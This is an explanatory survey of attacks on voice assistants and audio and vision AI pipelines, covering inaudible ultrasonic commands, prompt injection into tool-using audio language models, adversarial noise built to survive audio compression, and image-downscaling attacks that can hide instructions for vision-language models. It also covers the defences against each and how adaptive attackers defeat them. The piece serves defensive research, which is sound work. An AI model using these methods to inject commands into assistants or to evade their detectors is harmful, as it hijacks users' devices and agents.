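EarArray detects inaudible commands from the way a device blocks sound, rather than from distortion. At 500 Hz, a sound wave is about 69 centimetres long and bends easily around a smart speaker 10 centimetres wide, so microphones on all sides receive it almost equally. At 25 kHz, the wave is 1.4 centimetres long, and the speaker casts an acoustic shadow over the microphones on its far side. The squared term increases the difference between microphones, because the false speech weakens faster than the ultrasound that produces it. EarArray compares the strength and spectrum of the speech across the microphones, and a trained classifier decides whether the pattern is too uneven for a real voice.

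This requires at least three microphones and a separate recording from each. Outside developers can't get those recordings from commercial devices, so Zhang, Ji and colleagues built their own test devices. One was a cylinder with a microphone on top and four around the side, and the other was a phone-sized box with three. The smart speakers they surveyed have all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow is probably weaker, so the method may have worked better on the cylinder than it would on those products.

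The researchers played five commands, in synthetic voices and the recorded voices of 25 volunteers, through ordinary and ultrasonic loudspeakers. EarArray classified about 99 per cent of the playbacks correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 1.6 per cent of the genuine playbacks of any command. Accuracy on the phone-sized device was above 96.8 per cent.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues also tested three ways to evade EarArray. Accuracy stayed at 97.7 per cent or higher when they hid the source behind an obstacle or placed the device near walls. Two ultrasonic sources on opposite sides of the device worked better, because each reached the side that the device shielded from the other. When both sources were the same distance away, EarArray missed one attack in seven. Three years earlier, Roy and colleagues had rejected a similar method of comparing microphone signals after defeating it with two opposing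 beams. An attacker with more sources might even out the sound further, though each would need careful placement.

### A filter in front of the microphone

Ning and colleagues tried to remove the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone from outside. It contains an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape determines which frequencies it absorbs or amplifies. Each of its small cavities absorbs sound best near the frequency

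f₀ = c / 4(h + r)

where c is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. If h + r is 3.4 millimetres, that frequency is about 25 kHz. A single cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues managed with three by placing them 0.1 millimetres apart, so close that each broadens the range of its neighbours. In simulations, less than 15 per cent of the ultrasound got through, and the squared term weakens the resulting false speech further still.

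The researchers tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers, with 30 attempts for each attack. It blocked every ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic command at the ranges given in earlier attack studies, but some of those studies used stronger equipment. Roy and colleagues' array, for example, ran at 6 watts, while the loudspeaker in this test ran at 3. The result at half a metre is therefore more informative, and the cover still blocked more than 93 per cent of attacks at that distance. The resin also stopped all the light from a laser pointer, as measured by a light meter.

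MetaGuardian doesn't classify sounds, so it has no false alarms, but it changes everything the microphone records. A second, coiled structure amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz to spoil recordings that seem harmless to people but that speech recognisers transcribe as commands. In simulations of the phone version, the gain reached almost 79 times at 2.8 kHz, in a range that carries much of the detail of consonants. The devices still recognised all the genuine commands from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice. But these were short phrases such as "Play music", so the result is weak evidence of how a phone call or a recorded concert would sound. A cover meant only to stop ultrasound could leave the coil out.

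The phone version of the cover measures 40 × 25 × 15 millimetres, and a smart speaker needs a smaller block over each microphone. Ning and colleagues concede that the covers are bulky and unattractive and may disable features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. They also warn that an attacker could switch to frequencies outside the fixed band that the cover filters, or use electromagnetic interference, which puts a signal into the circuit without any sound.

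### Disrupting the attack inside the microphone

Ultrasound can also reach a phone through the table it lies on. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fixed an emitter under the table and sent commands through wood, glass, steel and plastic, so objects on the table did not shield the phone. Solids distort such commands because different frequencies travel through them at different speeds. The researchers compensated for this in advance, and the median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8 per cent on six phones.

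Their defence continuously plays a quiet signal at about 18 kHz through the phone's loudspeaker. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the two signals mix in the nonlinear part of the microphone and produce interference that masks the command. Without an attack, the signal has little to mix with and remains a faint sound far above the frequencies of speech. The researchers designed the interference to confuse a speech recogniser whatever the attack's timing and frequency.

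At 50 centimetres, the defence blocked more than 98 per cent of commands from each of three attacks, one through the air and two through the table. The researchers also played spoken wake phrases 100 times during an attack, and the defence did not stop the assistant from responding. Like the cover, the defence raises no alarms, so the relevant error is a genuine command that fails.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues varied the timing and frequency of the attacks but report no test against an attacker who knew the defence and adapted to it. Such an attacker might send a stronger signal, or one much higher in frequency than the defensive signal. An attack 3 kHz above the defensive signal should create interference around 3 kHz, where it can mask speech, but a much larger gap should push the interference above the speech band. This account does not explain why the measured success rate rose slightly with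 the attack's frequency.

The constant sound also uses some power, and an 18 kHz tone may bother children and pets that can hear it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues had objected to an earlier defence that emitted ultrasound continuously, citing reports of headaches and nausea. But that system used extra ultrasonic equipment, while SUAD's signal only has to travel from a phone's loudspeaker to its microphone.

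### Software and hardware fixes

| Defence | Where it acts | Who could add it to a device already sold | Everyday cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipRead | On the finished recording | The software's maker | False alarms |
| EarArray | On separate recordings from three or more microphones | The manufacturer, if the microphones are suitably placed | False alarms |
| SUAD | Inside the microphone, through sound from the loudspeaker | The software's maker | A constant high-pitched signal |
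| MetaGuardian | In front of the microphone | The owner | Bulk and altered sound |

Software is the practical choice for the billions of microphones already in use, because nobody is going to replace the chips inside old phones, while an update can reach millions of devices at little cost per device. The update usually has to come from the company that controls the assistant, because outsiders can't inspect the recording before the assistant acts on it. The detector must also run before any filtering that removes the traces it looks for. EarArray's software, for instance, first discards everything below 50 Hz, which would destroy the traces that LipRead needs.

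Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that a detector's warning may come after the assistant has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone also blocks the owner. Holding a suspicious command until the owner confirms it would avoid both problems, though it would add a short delay and an unnecessary question after each false alarm.

Hardware defences can keep ultrasound from reaching the nonlinear part, so the defender doesn't have to distinguish false speech from real commands. MetaGuardian and the ultrasound-suppressing microphone proposed in *DolphinAttack* both work this way. Roy and colleagues observe that just one extra microphone sensitive to ultrasound would be enough to detect these attacks, because it would record the ultrasound itself.

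Ning and colleagues note that microphones are closed chips with widely varying circuits, so changing them is expensive, and that an external cover avoids this expense but makes the device clumsier. For new products, a built-in ultrasonic filter or sensor is the better investment because it doesn't depend on spotting subtle traces that differ between models. It would still need testing for sound quality and for attacks sent through a table, which might reach the microphone through the device's case.

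### Current audio language models

All four defences were designed for voice assistants that wait for a wake phrase and then process a short command. An agent built on an audio language model may listen throughout a conversation, and an attacker's command can overlap with the user's speech. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-audio. In a simulated environment where the models could call tools but not cause real harm, DolphinAttack-style commands succeeded in 81.55 per cent of trials on average. In a physical test with a commercial AI phone and 20 volunteers, inaudible commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and the volunteers seldom noticed them.

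Liu, Li and colleagues built a software defence that separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and blocks the input if a second voice seems to be giving an instruction. It reduced the success rate of the DolphinAttack-type commands to 33.95 per cent. It wrongly blocked no genuine requests in a station, 0.5 per cent in street traffic, 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting room, which makes it hard to use in meetings. They did not test LipRead, EarArray, MetaGuardian or SUAD.

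The older defences might do better, since they look for ultrasound or its effects rather than for a second speaker. A colleague talking nearby would not leave a v² trace or an ultrasonic shadow. But the user's own voice could weaken both signs when it overlaps with the attack, because the recording would then contain both real and injected speech. MetaGuardian's filter should work much as before, because it acts on the sound before it reaches any model.

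SUAD's defence is the hardest to extrapolate to other models, because it lets the command through and relies on the recogniser failing to transcribe it. Among the 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at carrying out spoken requests during an attack, but it also followed the most injected commands. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that better audio perception makes models more sensitive to injected signals. If so, interference that kept an assistant from recognising commands in 2025 may not work on a model that is better at picking out speech from noise.

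## What audio compression and resampling remove and what they pass on

After a microphone and converter have turned sound into numbers, software usually compresses them. Speech measured 16,000 times a second at 16 bits per measurement takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), while an internet call may use only 24 kbps. A lossy codec saves this space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, so it can't restore the original exactly. Compression often also discards disturbances that attackers add to recordings, as researchers hoped for several years, but mainly when the attacker has not planned for compression.

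### How a codec chooses what to keep

An MP3 encoder splits sound into frequency bands and uses a model of human hearing to estimate how much error each band can contain before people notice. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, so the encoder stores masked bands coarsely or drops them, and uses its bits where errors would be audible. At low bitrates it drops more, usually starting with high frequencies. AAC, common in streaming, works similarly. Opus, the usual codec for internet calls, combines this approach with one designed for speech.

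Speech codecs also exploit the regularity of the voice. Linear predictive coding (LPC) estimates each measurement x(n) from the p measurements before it:

x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + a_p·x(n−p) + e(n)

The coefficients a₁ to a_p describe the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract over a few hundredths of a second. The remainder e(n) is roughly the buzz or hiss that the vocal tract shapes into speech. A codec can store the coefficients and a short description of the remainder instead of the whole waveform, but this tends to lose sound that doesn't fit this model of a voice.

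### Neural codecs and speech tokens

A neural codec learns from data what to keep. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, a quantiser replaces the vector with entries from learned lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns those entries back into sound. Many neural codecs use several codebooks in sequence, a method called residual vector quantisation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, write it as

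q_k = Q_k(r_k) and r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k

Here r₁ is the encoder's vector, and Q_k returns the entry in codebook k closest to r_k. The next codebook approximates the remainder, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries.

In a toy example that uses single numbers instead of vectors, the three codebooks might contain {0, 4, 8, 12}, {−1, 0, 1} and {−0.25, 0, 0.25}.

| Encoder's value | First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Decoder receives |
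|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.30 | 8 | −1 | 0.25 | 7.25 |
| 7.45 | 8 | −1 | 0.25 | 7.25 |
| 7.55 | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 7.75 |

Quantisation can erase a small disturbance or enlarge it, depending on where the value lies. For example, if the quantised levels are 0.5 apart and a boundary lies between 7.45 and 7.55, the difference between 7.30 and 7.45 disappears, while the smaller difference between 7.45 and 7.55 grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

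Adding codebooks preserves more detail but takes more bits. EnCodec, a neural codec from Meta, produces 75 vectors per second. With six codebooks, it uses 450 codes per second, or 4.5 kbps at 10 bits per code.

These codes are whole numbers from a fixed list, so a language model can predict the next one as it predicts the next text token. *LLM-Codec* (Chung, Chen and Lee, 2026) says most spoken language models use neural codecs for this reason. The codec converts sound to tokens and back, and the model can handle speech and text in one vocabulary.

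A drawback of this arrangement is that the same word can produce different tokens, because developers train codecs to reproduce sound, not to produce predictable tokens. In an example from Chung and colleagues, one speaker says "hello" twice, with slight differences in pitch, length and breath. The first of the four codes is the same both times, but the other three differ. Some of the differing codes are close in number, such as 3891 and 3892, but as with text tokens, the model can't infer anything from this closeness.

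Researchers retrained a codec to make its codes easier for a language model to predict. When models had to pick the coherent recording from each pair, a model using the new codes was right 61.6 per cent of the time. With the original codec the figure was 49.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. Ordinary codec tokens thus pass on many variations that don't affect the words, and an attacker's disturbance can be one of them.

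### Where recordings are re-encoded

A recording may pass through other codecs before it reaches the model's own front end. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) lists several common routes. The table includes these and adds the resampling described earlier.

| Route | Typical processing |
|---|---|
| Internet call | The calling software encodes speech with Opus or G.711 |
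| Voice note | The messaging app re-encodes it with Opus |
| Upload to a streaming service | The service converts it to AAC or MP3 |
| Input to an audio language model | The model's software resamples it, often to 16 kHz |

G.711, an old telephone codec, samples audio 8,000 times per second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4 kHz. Resampling to a lower rate also removes high frequencies. The standard software for AF-Next, an audio language model described in *SpectralBridge* (2026), resamples 32 kHz audio to 16 kHz, which discards everything above about 8 kHz.

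### Compression as a defence

A codec built around human hearing might remove a disturbance that is too quiet for people to hear. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested this on the speech recogniser ESPnet in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020). They added noise computed to cause transcription errors, then compressed the result to a 24 kbps MP3. On clean speech, the recogniser got 17.8 per cent of characters wrong. The noise raised this to 62.2 per cent, and compression brought it down to 57.4 per cent.

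That improvement is small, and most of the damage remained. Andronic and colleagues also report a relative reduction of 18.6 per cent, but they calculate it from a 70.5 per cent error rate measured before they converted the attack back into sound. The conversion accounted for more of that reduction than MP3 did.

MP3 compression increased errors on audio with ordinary noise. With moderate white noise, for example, it raised the error rate from 32.7 to 51.2 per cent. This suggests that MP3 affected the adversarial noise differently. But the adversarial noise was mostly loud enough to hear, so the experiment did not really test whether MP3 removes inaudible disturbances.

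Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that a speech recogniser still transcribed them as the attacker's phrase after MP3 compression. To survive compression, the disturbance had to be about 15 decibels stronger, or between five and six times the amplitude.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used signal processing to detect attacks instead of removing them. It transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after altering it slightly. The alteration should barely change the transcript of genuine speech, but it should stop a finely tuned disturbance from working and so produce a different text. If the transcripts differ by more than a set amount, WaveGuard flags the recording.

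The researchers tried five ways of altering the sound but did not test MP3. Three were simple: reducing the sampling rate and then restoring it, rounding the measurements more coarsely, and weakening very low and high frequencies. The other two rebuilt the recording from a compact description of speech, either LPC coefficients or a mel spectrogram.

They then repeated the test with an adaptive attacker who knew which alteration WaveGuard used. The table gives detection accuracy on an even mix of attacks and genuine recordings, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column shows how loud the attacker's noise was, relative to the speech, when it defeated each version. For comparison, the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels below a speaking voice.

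| Alteration | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker, same noise limit | Noise level that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate, then restore | 100% | 50% | −33 dB |
| Coarser rounding | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB |
| Frequency filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB |
| Rebuild from mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | −15 dB |
| Rebuild from LPC coefficients | 100% | 86% | −17 dB |

The three simple alterations failed against an adaptive attacker. To defeat the two rebuilding methods, the attacker had to add clearly audible noise. Hussain and colleagues explain that noise survives LPC only if it changes the coefficients, which describe the speech sounds. That is possible but hard to do quietly.

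These results came from 100 short recordings and older speech recognisers. The method doesn't carry over easily to models that answer freely instead of transcribing. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), an adapted version of WaveGuard distinguished attacks from genuine audio only slightly better than chance.

### Adversarial noise and EnCodec

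In July 2025, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested compression on Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They computed short noises that made the model output a chosen phrase, such as the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". They also played the noises from a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. In the main experiment, both the original files and the recordings worked every time.

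The researchers then altered the audio in ways they had not prepared the noise to survive.

| Treatment | Success with the original file | Success with the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20 per cent | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40 per cent or more | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75 per cent or less | 100% | 100% |
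| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

The recording was much easier to stop than the file, which favours the defender because noise played in a public place has to travel through the air. EnCodec stopped the recording at every bitrate, and Sadasivan and colleagues called it the most effective of the three defences. But they tested it with only one target phrase and did not check how well the model understood genuine speech after it had passed through EnCodec.

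The researchers also warned that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. They had already seen this with shifts in timing. Shifting the noise made it fail unless it had been prepared to tolerate shifts.

Prescott and colleagues examined the same question for neural codecs in March 2026. They attacked two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, with noise designed without accounting for compression. Whisper's word error rate rose from about 5 to 38 per cent. MP3 and Opus cut it to about 19 per cent, and three neural codecs cut it to between 9 and 11. The attack raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate only to 10 per cent. MP3 and Opus raised it further, to about 17, while the neural codecs lowered it to about 5 or 6.

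A moderate number of codebooks often seemed to work best. The codec blurred the speech when it used too few and preserved the attacker's noise when it used too many.

Prescott and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about the codec. Such an attacker improves the noise by seeing how small changes affect the result, but quantisation usually hides small changes, as in the first two rows of the toy example. A standard adaptive attack therefore made little progress, which made the codecs look very strong. When the researchers used an attack that took the codebooks into account, errors rose substantially and the advantage of a medium setting largely disappeared, which showed that much of the codecs' apparent strength had come from a weak test.

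### CodecAttack

In May 2026, Roh and colleagues described CodecAttack, which makes audio language models output a phrase of the attacker's choice even after the audio is compressed. A codec discards some parts of a sound and preserves others, so a disturbance reaches the model only if it lies in a part the codec preserves. The researchers therefore created the disturbance within the internal representation of a neural codec, mainly EnCodec, instead of adding it to the waveform.

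Researchers tested three open models in settings modelled on a bank's voice agent, an automated job interview and software that checks uploaded music. An attempt counted as successful only if the chosen phrase appeared word for word in the model's output. The average success rate was 85.5 per cent when the audio was compressed with Opus at moderate bitrates.

For comparison, the researchers built a waveform attack, prepared it for compression in the same way, and kept the overall noise level the same. These are the results for Qwen2-Audio on 50 banking requests.

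| Compression | CodecAttack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 24 kbps | 44% | 18% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The researchers had prepared the attack for Opus only, so its success with MP3 means an attacker need not know which codec a service uses. AAC stopped it almost completely here, but on the same banking requests Qwen2.5-Omni still produced the chosen phrase in 54 to 66 per cent of cases after AAC compression. The disturbance also survived AAC better in music than in speech, which the researchers attribute to how AAC distributes its bits when the bass is strong.

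Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks to frequency. CodecAttack placed 88.4 per cent of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1 per cent for the waveform attack. Within any one frequency band, Opus preserved both disturbances about equally well. Random changes to EnCodec's representation also produced sound mostly below 4 kHz, so the concentration comes largely from EnCodec's decoder.

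The waveform attack's success rate stayed between 22 and 26 per cent from 64 to 192 kbps on both Opus and MP3. If compression had defeated the attack, its success should have risen sharply as compression became lighter. The attack was therefore probably weak from the start, which makes the comparison less clear-cut than the researchers suggest.

Even when the disturbance was made inside a codec's representation, the attack also had to be prepared for compression to survive it at low bitrates. In one music test, a version of CodecAttack prepared without regard to compression succeeded every time on uncompressed audio but never on Opus at 32 kbps or below. The version prepared for compression succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time at those bitrates.

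The paper also states that no earlier attack had survived codec compression, but Carlini and Wagner had already reported one that survived MP3. CodecAttack is still strong evidence against relying on compression as a defence, whatever the reason the attack works.

CodecAttack needs white-box access to the target model, and a disturbance made for one of the three models did not work on the others. The attack delivers audio digitally, through an upload or an internet call, not through a loudspeaker in a room. The tests covered Opus, MP3 and AAC but not G.711, which many phone calls use. The third model, Audio Flamingo 3, was also harder to attack with speech, producing the chosen banking phrase in only 40 to 48 per cent of cases over Opus at moderate bitrates.

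The disturbance is also loud. In the comparison with the waveform attack, it had about a quarter of the power of the speech. In a test on 19 music clips, it was on average slightly stronger than the music. An automatic measure rated the altered speech as highly intelligible, so a listener would probably understand the original request and hear a poor recording, but not the phrase the attacker wanted. Carlini and Wagner's stronger noise and the WaveGuard results also suggest that making an attack survive compression makes it more audible.

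Heavier compression reduces the risk. At 16 kbps, Opus cut the attack success rate on the banking requests to 10 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, but only to 36 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. Such low bitrates also degrade genuine speech. Roh and colleagues suggest rebuilding the audio with a different kind of codec or varying the preprocessing at random, but they tested neither. For now, compression is a reasonable extra defence against attackers who haven't prepared for it, but a service that depends on it should test it against attacks designed to survive compression.

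### Resampling and aliasing

Lowering the sampling rate also removes high frequencies, so researchers have tried it as a defence. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports on two attacks after resampling the audio to 12 kHz and back to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 6 kHz. One attack stopped working, while 30 per cent of the other's examples still worked. In *ALIF* (2024), which tested about ten recordings, 38.64 per cent of attempts succeeded after a reduction to 12 kHz. The paper attributes these successes to disturbances that lie mainly in the frequency range of speech, which is also why CodecAttack still works after compression.

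Resampling can pass on a disturbance just under half the sampling rate. Genuine recordings contain little sound in that range because real anti-aliasing filters cut off gradually, but an attacker who supplies a digital file can put one there, where people hear less well. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) recommends that the server apply its own low-pass filter or check for unusual energy in that range.

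Besides letting disturbances through, resampling can add false sound, an effect called aliasing. If a resampler reduced a 48 kHz recording to 16 kHz without filtering it first, an 18 kHz tone, which most adults barely hear, would become a 2 kHz tone in the middle of the speech range. According to *SpectralBridge*, AF-Next's software filters first to prevent this.

There is little public evidence on whether deployed services make this mistake. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists "audio transformations" among other preprocessing steps that attackers might exploit, but it gives no audio results. The attacks it describes on named products all use images, as does the research behind the talk, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). Developers can check their own resampler without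 access to the model by giving it tones above the new limit and measuring what remains in the output.

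## How image downscaling can produce a different picture

When an image resizer skips its low-pass filter, the smaller picture can gain false patterns, much as a resampled audio recording can gain false tones. An attacker who supplies the picture can choose what appears. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a sheep so that it still looked like a sheep at full size but like a wolf once software shrank it for an image classifier. Most classifiers of the time accepted only one small size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software had to shrink nearly every picture first.

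Xiao and colleagues tried the attack on Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building neural networks. It worked against the default resizing method in each. It failed against two less common methods, area and Lanczos scaling, but the researchers had not studied these closely and warned against treating them as safe.

They then tested four commercial image recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. None of the companies disclosed how it resized pictures, but so few settings were plausible that the researchers could find the right one by trial within minutes. They altered 935 photographs, none of which showed a sheep, so that each would become a picture of a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every photograph a sheep or a goat. Azure tagged more than 60 per cent of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent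 confirmed the problem and began working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

A picture that changes when it shrinks could get past a content filter or deceive people who check training data. Someone checking a public dataset at full size would see sheep labeled "sheep", while a model trained on the shrunken pictures, which show wolves, would learn to call wolves sheep. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had done this, but they did produce the effect in mainstream web browsers, which rescale pictures to fit a page. The picture that appears after shrinking can also contain written instructions for a vision-language model.

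The attack works only if the software shrinks the picture considerably. A dark picture is hard to hide in a white one because the altered pixels show up as dots. Cropping or blurring the picture before resizing it usually prevents the attack from working, unless the attacker knows about that step and can compensate for it.

### Why a few pixels can decide the result

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to two quantities, the scaling ratio β and the kernel width, which they write as σ. In each direction, the resizer reads σ source pixels for every β that it moves along, so the share r of source pixels that can affect the result is at most

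r ≤ (σ_h · σ_v) / (β_h · β_v)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. If the values are the same in both directions, this is (σ/β)². When σ is at least as large as β, the formula gives 1 or more, and every source pixel can count.

The table compares two reductions for three methods whose kernels have a fixed width. The first reduces a picture from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, a ratio of 4, and the second starts with a picture twice as wide and twice as high.

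| Method | Kernel width | Largest share at ratio 4 | Largest share at ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.56% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |

Doubling the downscaling ratio cuts the share of source pixels that affect the output to a quarter of its previous value, as long as the kernel was already too narrow to cover every pixel. An attacker can't normally change the kernel, but can often increase the ratio by sending a larger picture.

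Nearest-neighbour scaling shows most clearly why it helps the attacker when only a small share of the pixels affects the result. At a ratio of 4, it copies one pixel from each block of 16. If every pixel in a block has a brightness of 200 and the attacker changes the copied one to 40, the block's average falls only to 190. A person viewing the full-size picture sees a very slightly darker area, while the model receives a pixel of brightness 40. By setting the copied pixel in every block, the attacker controls the whole small picture. At a ratio of 8, each block has 64 pixels, so the same change lowers the average only to 197.5 and is even harder to see.

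Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing. The altered pixels form a fine, regular pattern that repeats at exactly the resizer's sampling interval. The attacker designs this pattern so that resizing produces a chosen picture instead of the wavy bands of accidental aliasing.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because a kernel doesn't weight all the pixels it covers equally. For example, when a common bicubic kernel is centred halfway between two source pixels along each axis, the two inner pixels on that axis have weights of 9/16 each and the two outer ones have weights of −1/16 each. At a ratio of 4, this kernel uses every source pixel, but a quarter of them largely determine the result.

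At some whole-number ratios, the kernel's centre falls exactly on a source pixel, and the bilinear and bicubic formulas then give all neighbouring pixels a weight of zero. Quiring and colleagues found this in both OpenCV and TensorFlow. In the TensorFlow version they examined, all three methods in the table would have used only 6.25 per cent of the pixels at a ratio of 4. Pixels with zero weight can change without affecting the output, so different pictures can reach a model as identical data.

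### Kernel widths in common libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries: OpenCV, TensorFlow's image functions, and Pillow, which PyTorch used for resizing. The table gives the kernel widths in the versions they tested in 2020.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
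| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | Not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Two resizing methods with the same name can differ greatly in security. OpenCV's bilinear kernel is always two pixels wide, so it skips some source pixels once the downscaling ratio exceeds 2. Pillow's bilinear kernel widens with the ratio, so it never skips any.

Pillow's kernels also overlap. At a ratio of 4, its bilinear kernel is eight pixels wide but moves only four pixels at a time, so each source pixel contributes to two output pixels along each axis, or four in total. If an attacker changes a source pixel to set one output pixel, the change also affects the other three. Correcting those requires more changes, which soon become visible. Pillow's bicubic and Lanczos kernels overlap even more.

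Area scaling uses blocks that don't overlap, but it gives every pixel in a block the same weight. In the example above, it would produce 190, which is roughly what a person sees. To bring the output down to 40, the attacker would have to change at least 13 of the 16 pixels, for instance by making 12 black and setting one to 40. With that many pixels changed, anyone looking at the full-size image would see the hidden picture instead of the original.

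Pillow's developers widened the kernels to improve downscaling quality, not for security. According to the release notes for Pillow *2.7.0*, the bilinear and bicubic methods had previously used a fixed 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 pixels, which "gave an unsatisfactory result for downscaling". The change came more than four years before Xiao and colleagues described the attack. But software that called Pillow's resize function without naming a method still got nearest-neighbour scaling until Pillow *7.0.0* (January 2020) changed the default to bicubic.

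Pillow still always uses nearest-neighbour scaling for pure black-and-white pictures and for those that store colours as entries in a palette, as GIFs do. Developers can avoid this for palette pictures by converting them to full colour before resizing. According to the guide *Image resize*, nearest neighbour is also the default for certain formats with a stated number of bits, such as 16-bit greyscale.

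The defaults in the other libraries are still weak. In the documentation for a pre-release of version 5, OpenCV's developers recommend area scaling for shrinking pictures, but the default is bilinear. TensorFlow also defaults to bilinear, and its anti-aliasing option, which widens the kernel, is off by default. The Keras 3 framework also defaults to bilinear with anti-aliasing off, according to R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*. In all three, setting one option in the code would remove most of the risk.

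### Tests with a classifier and human viewers

An attack succeeds only if the model recognizes the small picture as the attacker's target and people see nothing suspicious in the large one. Quiring and colleagues tested both requirements with 600 source photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, pairing each with a target photograph of something else. The source pictures covered five ranges of scaling ratio (2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10), with 120 pictures in each.

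The researchers tested the attack's effect on a model using VGG19, a standard image classifier that takes 224 × 224 pixel images. An attack met the first requirement if at least one of VGG19's top five predictions for the shrunken picture matched one of its top five for the target. The attack succeeded against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. Only Pillow's bilinear scaling noticeably reduced the success rate, to 87 per cent. By this measure alone, Pillow would have looked almost as vulnerable as the other two libraries.

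The researchers then showed manipulated pictures to 36 people, three for each range of ratios. The viewers said whether they could see the source picture's subject, the hidden picture's subject, or something unrelated. An attack counted as unnoticed only if a viewer chose the source alone. At ratios above 5, most manipulations in OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the viewers spotted the hidden subject every time.

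The viewers knew that a picture might contain more than one subject, and the hidden one was among their options. People who glance at a picture on a web page are less attentive, so manipulations at lower ratios might also escape notice in practice. The bicubic results also show how much the unequal weights matter. At a ratio of 5, a fixed bicubic kernel can use up to 64 per cent of the source pixels, but most of them have so little weight that the attacker can leave them nearly unchanged.

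Quiring and colleagues next tested an adaptive attack against Pillow, limiting how many pixels the attack could change strongly to try to hide it better. In 120 attempts for each scaling method, the attack never succeeded against bilinear scaling and succeeded once against bicubic scaling, but that picture showed obvious traces of the target.

The original attack doesn't apply to area scaling, so the researchers designed two new ones. One changed every pixel in a block slightly, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target picture after downscaling, but the target was also visible beforehand. The researchers compared the altered pictures with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that is higher when two pictures are more alike. They considered 25 dB a close match, with a typical difference of about 14 brightness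 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The new attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 dB, or differences of about 95 and 118 levels. Even when the attacker could pick the most suitable source picture for each target, the averages rose only to 16 and 12 dB, and the target was still visible.

### Repairing the pixels before scaling

Robust scaling dilutes the altered pixels but leaves them in the picture. The classifier no longer assigns the picture to the attacker's target class, but the remaining noise can keep it from recognising the original. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two filters that repair the picture before it is resized. Both require the defender to know exactly which pixels the resizer will use. They replace each of those pixels with a value taken from its neighbours, ignoring any neighbours that the resizer will also use.

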